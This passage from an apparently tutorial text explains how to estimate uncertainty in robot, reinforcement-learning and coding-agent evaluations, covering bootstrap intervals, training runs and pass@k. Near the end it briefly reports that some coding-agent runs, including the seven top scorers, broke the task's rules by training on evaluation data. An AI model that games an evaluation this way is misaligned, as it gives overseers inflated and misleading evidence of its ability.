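If the simulated average is 0.60 and real scores average 0.08 lower than the simulated scores they are paired with, the estimate is 0.52. The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, however large it is.

Whether this is more precise than using the real trials alone depends on the second sum. With very many simulator runs, the first sum has almost no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is close to $V(Y-f)/n$. Real trials alone give $V(Y)/n$. The simulator therefore helps only if

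$$V(Y-f) < V(Y), \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \rho > \frac{\sigma_f}{2\sigma_Y},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between paired real and simulated scores, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_Y$ are their standard deviations. If the scores are equally spread out, the correlation has to exceed 0.5. A simulator that is always 0.3 too pessimistic would be perfectly useful. One with the right average but no ability to predict which objects cause trouble would only add noise.

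Badithela and colleagues took a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on about 120 other objects, most of them toy kitchen items. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 objects tested both physically and in simulation, plus 700 simulated ones, the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score shrank from 0.187 to 0.160. Using the simulator reduced the number of real trials needed for this precision by over 25%. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was just over 20%.

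They then repeated the second test without one of its four starting positions. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and the simulator no longer saved any physical trials. The omitted position was difficult both in reality and in simulation, which had produced much of the correlation. The simulator could not predict the differences among the three easier positions. An evaluator should therefore measure the correlation under the conditions of the planned test before building a large set of simulated scenes.

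More simulation cannot make up for too few paired trials. Badithela and colleagues increased simulated runs to 50,000, but their best method stopped improving after about 5,000 because the extra runs did not reduce the uncertainty in the correction.

The guarantee also requires the paired and the simulation-only objects to come from the same population. In these experiments, the simulation-only objects came from an online collection of 3D models. The researchers removed types with no real counterpart, but the remaining models could still be easier or harder to grasp than the real objects. This would bias the estimate, and the paired trials would not reveal it.

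### New objects need many objects

A laboratory that wants to show that its robot can handle unfamiliar objects might buy five objects and test the robot 20 times on each, for a total of 100 trials. If two of the five objects are unusually slippery, more trials with the same objects will measure the robot's success rate on them more precisely, but they won't make the sample of objects more typical.

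Suppose the evaluator picks $m$ objects at random and tests each $k$ times. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the true success rates between objects, and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance of a single trial with a given object. The standard error of the overall success rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}} .$$

More trials per object reduce only the second term. For an average success rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 points between objects, the results are:

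| Objects | Trials per object | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 14.0 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 13.4 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 7.8 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |

With five objects, 4,900 additional trials achieve almost nothing. Using 100 different objects once each is much better, but gives little information about any single object.

Abuelsamen recommends 20 objects with five trials each for a rough check, and about 93 objects for a claim accurate to within 10 percentage points. The second figure is based on one success or failure per object, so repeated trials would reduce it somewhat. Current practice is far below both figures. Only 40 of the 113 papers state how many unfamiliar objects they used, and half of those used ten or fewer.

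The same reasoning applies to starting positions. The shirt-folding test had 25 trials per policy but only five arrangements, so its success rates mainly apply to those five. The Toyota team used 50 different arrangements once each, so its results are much better evidence about arrangements in general. Its tests with unfamiliar objects used at least five new versions of each important object. Fifty trials with so few versions can show how the robot handles those items, but not how it would handle new ones in general.

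Matching the objects that two policies face also helps, but the number of objects still matters if one policy is better with mugs and the other with plates. The number of tasks matters too. The Toyota team's pooled physical results cover eight tasks, so they are good evidence that broad training helped on those eight and weaker evidence that it would help on others.

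## Atari benchmarks: when the training run is the unit

The Toyota team tested each policy carefully, but training the same model again would have produced a somewhat different policy with a different success rate. This is because random numbers set the network's starting weights, the order of the training data and the agent's exploration. More rollouts give a better estimate of how well one policy performs, which is what someone about to deploy it needs to know. A researcher who claims that a new training method works better needs to know how well the method's policies perform in general, and that requires more training runs.

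### Runs and rollouts

Suppose a researcher trains $m$ policies with the same method and tests each for $n$ rollouts. Let $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviation of the policies' true mean returns, and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation of returns between rollouts of one policy. The variance of the overall average is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{mn} .$$

This is the formula for a robot tested on several objects, with training runs in place of objects. If the standard deviation is 10 points between runs and 30 between rollouts, the standard errors are:

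| Training runs | Rollouts per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 200 | 5.9 |
| 3 | unlimited | 5.8 |
| 6 | 100 | 4.3 |

Doubling the number of runs reduces the standard error here much more than doubling the rollouts per run, which has almost no effect. Treating the 300 rollouts in the first row as independent would give a standard error of 1.8, less than a third of the true value. A researcher can avoid this mistake by averaging each run's rollouts first and then calculating the standard error from the three averages.

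Three averages also give a poor estimate of the spread between runs. To allow for this, a standard 95% interval multiplies the estimated standard error by 4.3 with three runs and by 2.6 with six, instead of 1.96. The interval typically extends about 26 points either side of the mean with three runs and 11 with six.

The best split depends on what training costs. If one training run costs as much as $C$ rollouts, the most precise design for a given budget has

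$$n = \frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_r}\sqrt{C}$$

rollouts per run. With the spreads above and a training run that costs as much as 10,000 rollouts, this is 300.

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured these components for two agents, one with a memory and one without, that search a small grid for a red ball. Each agent had 30 training runs, and each final policy played the same 64 test maps several times. Only about a quarter of the variance in the gap between the agents came from the randomness of the test. Detecting a 5-point gap in success rate would take 43 training runs per agent if each run were evaluated once, and still 36 if each were evaluated three times.

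The opposite was true of another common measure, a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had learned the task. A run passed if its success rate reached 75% at two consecutive checkpoints. About 76% of the variance in this verdict was test noise, and replaying the same checkpoints with new random numbers changed it for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. With three evaluations, the number of runs needed to detect a 10-point difference fell from 93 to 46. A small pilot with repeated tests can show which situation applies before the main experiment.

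### What 100 runs changed on Atari

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed how much published rankings depended on a few training runs. They studied Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which an agent may train for only 100,000 steps per game, or two to three hours of play. Most earlier papers used three or five runs per game. Researchers rescaled each score so that random play scored 0 and an average human scored 1, averaged the runs for each game, and reported the median over the 26 games.

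Agarwal and colleagues trained each algorithm 100 times on every game and scored each run by its average return over 100 test episodes. With some extra runs, the total was 18,200 training runs, which took at least 2,400 days of GPU time. They could then draw small groups of runs from this collection to see what a typical paper might have reported.

The medians varied so much that some published comparisons probably ranked algorithms in the wrong order. For example, DER may be better than OTR, although its published median was lower. With five runs, the 95% interval for the improvement of one version of DrQ over DER was 0.01 to 0.21. For the improvement of SPR, a newer algorithm, over DrQ, it was −0.09 to 0.18, so five runs could not establish which was better. SPR's advantage over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs confirmed it.

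Comparing SPR with a copy whose scores were artificially raised shows how many runs the median needs. Detecting a 25% improvement took about 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. The median is also biased in small samples, because noise changes which games end up in the middle. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of its average improvement over DrQ.

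Some comparisons were biased by how papers selected their scores, which more runs would not have fixed. The paper introducing the CURL algorithm reported the best of ten evaluations during training, which inflates the score just as picking the best checkpoint does. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER by this rule, it scored far above CURL's published result. The SUNRISE paper reported the best of eight settings for each game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this by giving DER a dummy setting that did nothing, and the selection alone reproduced much of SUNRISE's reported gain.

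They found similar problems on the ProcGen games, where one method reported as an improvement on another had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating it on a randomly chosen game.

### Resampling the training runs

Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating intervals with a stratified bootstrap. For $N$ runs on each of $M$ games, it works as follows:

1. For each game separately, draw $N$ scores at random from that game's $N$ runs. The same run can come up more than once.
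2. Calculate the overall result, such as the mean, from the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this many times. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

"Stratified" means that each draw takes $N$ scores from every game. The interval therefore describes how the results might vary if someone repeated the training on the same games, but doesn't cover a different choice of games. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, the intervals became much wider.

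The bootstrap works poorly with very few runs on a single game. With three runs, there are 27 equally likely resamples, of which one repeats the lowest score three times and another repeats the highest. Each has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval always runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores vary symmetrically around the true mean, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

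Combining many games helps because their errors partly cancel. But resampling $N$ runs gives a variance estimate that averages only $(N-1)/N$ of the true variance. Under a normal approximation, a nominal 95% interval for a mean over many games covers the true value about 89% of the time with three runs, 92% with five and 94% with ten. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' test, in which the intervals were too narrow with three runs but good with ten.

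### Performance profiles and the interquartile mean

A performance profile shows all the scores at once. If $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on game $m$, the height of the profile at a score $\tau$ is the share of runs that did better:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\,\#\{(m,n) : x_{m,n} > \tau\} .$$

The profile looks like an upside-down version of the cumulative curves for Craftax, but those curves describe episodes of fixed policies, while each data point here is the average score of a whole training run. A single extreme run can change the profile's height by at most $1/(MN)$.

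The profiles of two algorithms often cross. On the longer version of the Atari benchmark, IQN appeared better than Rainbow at scores above twice the human level and worse at scores below that. When profiles cross, researchers who need a single number must decide which scores matter.

The mean is sensitive to a few games with enormous scores. Two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on James Bond, and with 55 games, one such score adds about 0.9 to the mean. The median can be too insensitive, since an algorithm could score zero on almost half the games without changing it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all $MN$ scores and averages the rest. It has much less bias than the median and needs far fewer runs to detect the same improvement.

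### What the interquartile mean hides

The interquartile mean is a sensible summary of typical performance, but it is a poor measure of safety because the worst quarter of scores may contain all the failures. Suppose one method produces a useless policy with a score of 0 in 20% of training runs and a perfect one with a score of 1 in the rest. Another method always produces a policy that scores 0.9:

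| Measure | Fails in 20% of runs | Always scores 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mean of the worst quarter | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Average shortfall below 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The unreliable method scores better only on the interquartile mean. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest the two measures in the last rows, so a paper that follows all their advice would show the problem. If the scores are costs instead of returns, the interquartile mean drops the highest quarter, so the worst scores are still left out. When the interquartile mean combines scores from 26 games, an algorithm could fail completely on six of them without any of those scores entering the average.

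Real training runs do fail this often. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO, a widely used algorithm, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30 of the 100 runs failed. The interquartile mean would drop 25 of these failures, leaving only about 5 among the 50 runs it averages.

The usual band of one standard deviation around the mean misses them too. If a share $p$ of runs score 0 and the rest score 1, the lower end of the band is

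$$(1-p) - \sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which is above 0 whenever fewer than half of the runs fail. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend showing the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs instead. They also point out that a confidence interval for the mean describes something else entirely, since it shrinks towards zero as runs are added while the spread between runs stays the same. Someone who will train one policy and deploy it has to plan for that spread.

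Percentiles can also show when a few runs are enough. Tanaka and Mahmood trained DQN, an early Atari algorithm, 100 times on each of five Atari games, and did the same with its successor, Rainbow. Averaged over the games, Rainbow's 5th percentile was 49 on a scale of 0 to 100 and DQN's 95th percentile was 28, so one run of each would usually rank them correctly. But Rainbow's runs varied almost as much as DQN's. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles was 14 points for Rainbow and 17 for DQN.

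Averaging a score over 100 test episodes hides rare disasters within a run, so for safety it is better to calculate the hazard rate or worst-decile mean for each policy first, and then count how many policies cross a limit. Each training run then has a yes-or-no outcome, and the binomial intervals apply. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) counts successful runs this way, with 50 training runs per method. If none of the 50 learns the task, the Wilson interval for the probability of success still extends up to 7.1%.

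If three training runs are all safe, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of unsafe runs is 63%, and with ten safe runs it is 26%. A method that fails as often as PPO did on the pendulum would produce three good policies in a row 34% of the time.

### How many training runs are enough

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that ranking algorithms reliably often takes more runs than researchers can feasibly do. They ran eight algorithms on 14 small, classic tasks about 334,000 times each and treated the resulting scores as the true ones. They then checked whether bootstrap intervals from smaller samples of these runs contained the true scores. They conclude that researchers should not rely on these intervals with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and task, and that finding the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of runs.

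Agarwal and colleagues found ten runs adequate for an interval, but Jordan and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time. To meet it, they needed much more extreme percentiles of the resampled scores, which small samples estimate badly. Finding the best algorithm also takes many more runs when the leading ones are close than when one is clearly ahead.

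They argue more broadly that benchmarks show which algorithm scored higher but not why. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, for example, the agent with memory succeeded 25 points more often and was ahead in 29 of 30 paired runs, so the gap was real. But an agent of the same size without memory came within about 3 points once it could see how much time had passed. Most of the apparent benefit of memory therefore came from keeping track of time, which more runs of the original comparison would not have revealed.

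The number of runs needed depends on the spread between them. For two methods with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs, 80% power to detect a gap $\Delta$ requires about

$$m \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per method, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. In *MLToolBench* (2026), by contrast, the success rates of a language-model agent varied by only about 1 point between runs, and three runs per method were plenty to separate averages of 69% and 48%. All of those runs started from the same fine-tuned model, however, so they leave out any variation from earlier training.

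Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread reliably. If their standard deviation is 1 point and scores are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.5 to 6.3 points. Tomilin and colleagues saw this when they repeated their robot experiments 20 times. On average, the 95% interval extended above and below the mean by 90% of its value with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the eight tasks, though, the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three happened to have similar scores.

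Adding training runs in stages can reduce the number needed. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) presents a sequential test for training runs, similar in purpose to the one for robot trials. The test starts with, say, five runs per algorithm and adds five more at a time until it finds a difference or reaches a maximum. Five runs each were enough to separate the algorithms SAC and PPO on the HalfCheetah running task, but on the Hopper task the test found no difference between them after 30 runs each.

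### How many runs papers use

Mathieu and colleagues also counted the runs in papers from ICML 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. Of 18 papers that tested on a popular set of simulated robots, 11 used three to five runs and only three used more than ten.

Recent papers suggest that small numbers of training runs are still common. *CIG* (2026), on exploration, uses five throughout. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) mostly uses three to five, but ten for its hardest driving task. *XQCfD* (2026) and *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use ten. The studies of Craftax and satellite inspection each used three per setting. These examples are not a representative sample, so they cannot show whether practice has improved since 2022.

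Reporting has changed more visibly. Both *CIG* and *XQCfD* use the interquartile mean with a stratified bootstrap, and *CIG* calls this the field's accepted way to report results. But the shaded bands in different papers can cover different intervals. *XQCfD* shows the middle 80% of the bootstrap results, while *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* shows a 99% interval, which would be about twice as wide for the same data.

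Repeated runs are still needed when the seed is fixed, because a fixed seed only shows how the method performs with those particular random numbers and may not even reproduce the run. Reveron-Fonseca obtained identical network weights when repeating runs on a laptop processor. But Agarwal and colleagues repeated 100 Atari runs with the same seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because GPU calculations can differ slightly each time and training amplifies the differences.

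### One more training update

Even within a single run, the result depends on exactly when training stops. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) studied this in *Moments Matter* with four simulated walking and running robots. Training improves a policy through many small updates, each based on a minibatch, a random batch of recent experience. They applied one such update to a trained policy and measured the new policy's return. They then repeated this from the same original policy with other minibatches, using 10,000 per robot in one experiment.

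The resulting returns come from many slightly different policies, whereas the return distribution of a fixed policy reflects only luck within its rollouts. The table shows their standard deviation, averaged over ten training runs, for PPO and for a modified version that discourages states where the predicted returns have heavy tails:

| Robot | PPO | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 77 |
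| HalfCheetah | 265 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 196 |

The modification reduced the spread by about 75% on Walker2D but increased it by more than half on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the modification helps when PPO's predictions of return are unreliable, and those predictions tracked the actual returns best on HalfCheetah. Four robots are too few to establish this. The spread may also include ordinary variation between episodes, because they describe only one measured return for each updated policy.

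Variation between nearby checkpoints also increases the measured differences between training runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* reports returns for which a typical DQN run had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points over its last 20 checkpoints, depending on the version and the task. The standard deviation for the paper's own method was at most 0.6. The DQN runs differed more from each other when the researchers scored only the final checkpoint than when they smoothed over several.

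## Coding agents: the same task run many times

The Atari agents differed because researchers had trained them separately. Evaluators of coding agents usually test a language model that someone else has already trained, so the variation comes from the rollouts. Coding benchmarks contain many tasks, and most evaluators let the agent attempt each task once. The score then depends on which tasks are in the benchmark and how each attempt happened to go.

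A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold (or harness), the program that connects the model to a computer. A widely used benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks based on real problem reports from the code-sharing site GitHub. A rollout on one task works as follows:

1. The scaffold gives the model the problem report and a list of tools, such as a command line.
2. The model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The response usually ends with a command, for example to search the code for a function.
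3. The scaffold runs the command and adds its output to the conversation.
4. The model reads the whole conversation and responds again, until it finishes or reaches a limit.
5. The benchmark software applies the agent's changes to the code and runs a set of tests. The rollout succeeds if they pass.

One rollout on each of the 500 tasks makes a benchmark run, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

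### Why identical rollouts diverge

At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, but rollouts of the same task still differ in practice because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations. That order can change with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software takes.

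*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two rollouts at temperature 0 in which a model had to add a method to a class in Django, a framework for building websites. The first 93 tokens were the same. At token 94, one rollout continued with a plan to "search for" the class and the other with a plan to "check" the source code. The first rollout then searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

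Rollouts typically diverge within the first 1% of their text. For one model, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. Many such differences are harmless changes of wording, so we can't infer from their position alone how much the results vary. Bjarnason and colleagues measured that variation by repeating the whole benchmark.

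### Ten runs of the same benchmark

They tested three models with two scaffolds at two temperatures, which makes 12 configurations. Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation between the ten benchmark runs:

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
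| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. A researcher who ran the benchmark once could have reported any score between the best and the worst. The gap would grow with more runs, so the standard deviation is better for planning.

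Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any row. Some of the values rose, but ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so the increases may be chance. The setting did lower DeepSWE-preview's score, by 11 and 15 points.

One run is enough to detect large differences. Devstral-2 scored 29 points higher with one scaffold than with the other, far more than the noise. For small gains, we can use the formula for comparing training methods, replacing the standard deviation between training runs with the one between benchmark runs. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power takes 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point gain takes 36. Detecting the 1-point gain would need 36,000 rollouts in total.

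These numbers depend on the agent and the benchmark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points does not apply universally and advises teams to measure their own. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of 32 web applications, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for two other Claude models. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but a sixfold difference suggests that one model's noise level does not reliably predict another's.

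### Agents with the same average

Suppose one agent has a 0.9 probability of solving each task on any attempt, while another always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have an average success rate of 90%. If each agent attempts every task eight times, the first succeeds all eight times on $0.9^8$, or 43%, of tasks, while the second does so on 90%.

Three measures separate such agents. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability that the agent solves task $i$ in one rollout.

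- pass@1 is the chance of success in one rollout, $\rho_i$.
- pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ rollouts, $1-(1-\rho_i)^k$.
- pass^k is the chance of success in all $k$ rollouts, $\rho_i^k$.

The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. Pass@8 is almost 100% for the first agent above and exactly 90% for the second. The first agent is more useful to someone who can easily check each result and try again, while the second is better for someone who needs the same task to work every time.

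The true $\rho_i$ are unknown. If the agent solves task $i$ in $C_i$ of $N$ rollouts, the unbiased estimates for that task are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{N-C_i}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \frac{\binom{C_i}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}} .$$

The first formula is one minus the share of all possible groups of $k$ rollouts in which every rollout failed. The second is the share of those groups in which every rollout succeeded. Both need at least $k$ rollouts per task.

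Estimating pass^k as $(C_i/N)^k$ gives a value that is too high on average. Suppose a task has a true success probability of 50% and is run twice. The true pass^2 is 25%. The formula gives 100% if both rollouts succeed, 25% if one does and 0% if neither does, which averages 37.5%. The unbiased estimate is 100% if both succeed and 0% otherwise, which averages 25%.

Raising the benchmark's overall score to the power $k$ is a different mistake, because it assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. Devstral-2 with the nano-agent scaffold had a pass@1 of 63.5%, so under that assumption its pass^5 would be about 10% and its pass@5 about 99%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 49.1% and 76.2%. This agent therefore resembles the second example more than the first, since it nearly always solves many tasks and nearly always fails many others. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym was less consistent.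 It solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five rollouts and 15.5% all five times.

The measures can also show what training has changed. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compare a language model before and after further training with reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks, such as handling bookings and bank customers' requests. The average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in the five business settings, and the estimates of pass^k also rose. But pass@5 did not change significantly, and pass@20 stayed almost the same. This suggests that training mainly made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

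For hazards, the counterpart of pass@k is the chance of at least one harm in $k$ uses. If each use independently causes harm with probability $h$, this chance is $1-(1-h)^k$, the same formula that converts a per-step risk into a per-rollout risk. A 1% risk per use becomes 63% over 100 uses. When customers repeat the same task, the chance also depends on how the risk is spread over tasks. Suppose one agent has a 1% risk on every task, while another always causes harm on 1% of tasks and never on the others. If many customers each repeat their own task 100 times, the first agent harms 63% of them at least once, and the second harms 1% of them every time. If each customer instead runs 100 different, randomly chosen tasks, the chance of at least one harm is 63% with either agent.

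### New rollouts are not new tasks

An evaluator might want to know how well an agent does on the 500 tasks in a benchmark, or how well it would do on other tasks of the same kind. More rollouts of these tasks can make the first estimate as precise as the evaluator needs, but they improve the second much less.

Repeating an easy task mostly produces more successes on that task, just as repeated trials with one object reveal little about how a robot handles others. Milletarì and Kundu use the same formula with tasks in place of objects. For $M$ randomly chosen tasks with $N$ rollouts each, the variance of the average score is

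$$\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{w}{MN},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\rho_i$ between tasks and $w$ is the average of $\rho_i(1-\rho_i)$, the variance of a single rollout on a given task. On a fixed set of tasks, the first term disappears.

For results that are either success or failure, the two parts have a fixed sum. If $\mu$ is the average success probability, then

$$\tau^2+w = \big(E[\rho^2]-\mu^2\big)+\big(\mu-E[\rho^2]\big) = \mu(1-\mu).$$

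This makes it possible to split the uncertainty in Devstral-2's score of 63.5%. The sum is $0.635 \times 0.365$, or 0.232. The standard deviation of 1.1 points between benchmark runs implies that $w$ is $500 \times 0.011^2$, or about 0.06, which leaves about 0.17 for $\tau^2$. In percentage points, the standard errors are:

| Rollouts per task | For these 500 tasks | For new tasks of the same kind |
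|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.88 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.85 |

Treating the 5,000 rollouts in the second row as independent would give a standard error of 0.68, which is about twice the correct value for the 500 tasks and about a third of the correct value for new tasks.

The error is larger when there are few tasks. In a simulated example by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 rollouts of each, the correct standard error for new tasks is 7.3 points, but pooling all 400 rollouts gives 2.5. Even unlimited rollouts of those 20 tasks would reduce the correct standard error only to about 7.1.

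The comparison of the model before and after training shows how easily uncertainty about the tested tasks can be confused with uncertainty about new ones. The reported standard errors of the gains in the five business settings are 0.8 to 1.2 points. These match what random variation between rollouts alone would produce with 20 rollouts per task, so they appear to describe only the gains on the tested tasks. The uncertainty for new tasks would be larger, because the effect of training varied from task to task. In the banking setting, for example, the observed success rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28.

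The formula also assumes that the benchmark's tasks are independent random draws from the tasks of interest. Tasks from the same software project may be similar in difficulty, in which case 500 tasks give less information than 500 unrelated ones. More rollouts cannot correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

### When one rollout per task is enough

An evaluator with a budget for 500 rollouts could run 500 tasks once or 50 tasks ten times. With Devstral-2's variances, the standard error for new tasks is 2.15 points with 500 tasks and 6.0 with 50. If more tasks are available at no extra cost, running each one once is the most precise way to estimate an average. The uncertainty is also simple to calculate, because the usual coin-flip formula for the variance of an average over $M$ tasks, $\mu(1-\mu)/M$, already includes both the variance between tasks and the variance between runs of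 the same task.

This argument against running every task many times holds if the evaluator wants an average over many independent tasks and does not need to detect small differences. It fails in three common situations. The benchmark may have no more tasks to add. The evaluator may need to know how reliably the agent solves each task, and one rollout per task cannot distinguish the two agents that both average 90%. Or the evaluator may be comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks. Differences in task difficulty then partly cancel out, so random variation between rollouts makes up more of the remaining error.

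*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each. If all five runs of each task agree, one run per task gives the same score as five, but an evaluator with only one run per task cannot tell whether further runs would agree. As a compromise, the paper proposes running every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, which takes 1,100 runs instead of 4,400.

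The second runs are enough to estimate $w$. Two rollouts of task $i$ disagree with probability $2\rho_i(1-\rho_i)$, so half the share of pairs that disagree is an estimate of $w$. For Devstral-2, about 12% of pairs should disagree.

Evaluators who can run more repeats can concentrate them on the tasks with the least predictable results. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) reports that this reduced the variance of the benchmark average by 13% to 34% compared with repeating every task equally often, at budgets of 8 to 64 rollouts per task. Some leaderboards now require repeats. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on a command line, requires at least five trials per task.

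Reducing the number of tasks is riskier on some benchmarks than on others. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) found that reaching the same conclusions as the full benchmark about which agent is better required 15% of the tasks for AppWorld and 90% for SWE-bench Verified.

### How often one run gives the wrong order

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found that single-run evaluations ranked models wrongly 29.3% of the time. The agents answered questions by searching and reading short texts, and did no coding. Four models each answered 200 questions from the HotpotQA dataset ten times. Mehta then simulated 10,000 single-run evaluations by picking one of the ten answers at random for each question and model.

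A simulated evaluation counted as wrong if it ranked the four models in any order other than the one from all ten runs. The ten-run averages were 81.5%, 79.6%, 73.7% and 72.2%. The top two and the bottom two were each less than 2 points apart, and swapping either pair made the evaluation wrong. The 29% figure is therefore not how often a single run picks the worse of two models, and it would be much lower with larger gaps.

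Mehta gives a 95% interval of 28.4% to 30.1%, but this includes only the random error of 10,000 simulations, not the error from the choice of questions. With 200 questions, the standard error of one model's average for new questions can be as large as 3 points, so another set of questions might well reverse the order of the two closest models. Mehta also ran the models on 50 SWE-bench tasks, but had success rates for only ten of them, too few to calculate a similar figure for coding.

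In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied one coding task in much greater depth. An agent had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw. The researchers ran six combinations of scaffold and model 52 times each.

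The median standard deviation across identical runs was 0.0107, slightly more than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst combinations. With three runs per combination, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons. Detecting the differences between scaffolds would take about 39 to 113 runs of each scaffold.

Even so, a few runs were useful for getting a better program. Choosing the best of three rule-following runs, based on separate evaluation data, typically raised the score on the hidden flights by 0.0081 over a single run. Checking that runs followed the rules was essential because ten of the 312, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the rules on how to use the data, for example by training on the evaluation data.

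This experiment is strong evidence about the flight task, which is what a team with that task needs. It is weak evidence about which agent is better at programming in general, because all 312 runs used the same task.

### Where current agents stand

Coding agents have improved so much that SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the best ones. As of September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark. Devstral 2, the strongest model in the 60,000-rollout study, ranks 76th of 88 with 62.8%.

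At a true score of 97%, the standard deviation between benchmark runs is at most 0.76 points, which is smaller than for most of the older agents. But the gaps between models' scores have also shrunk. First and third place are only four tasks apart, and confirming a true difference of that size could take about 16 runs of each model.

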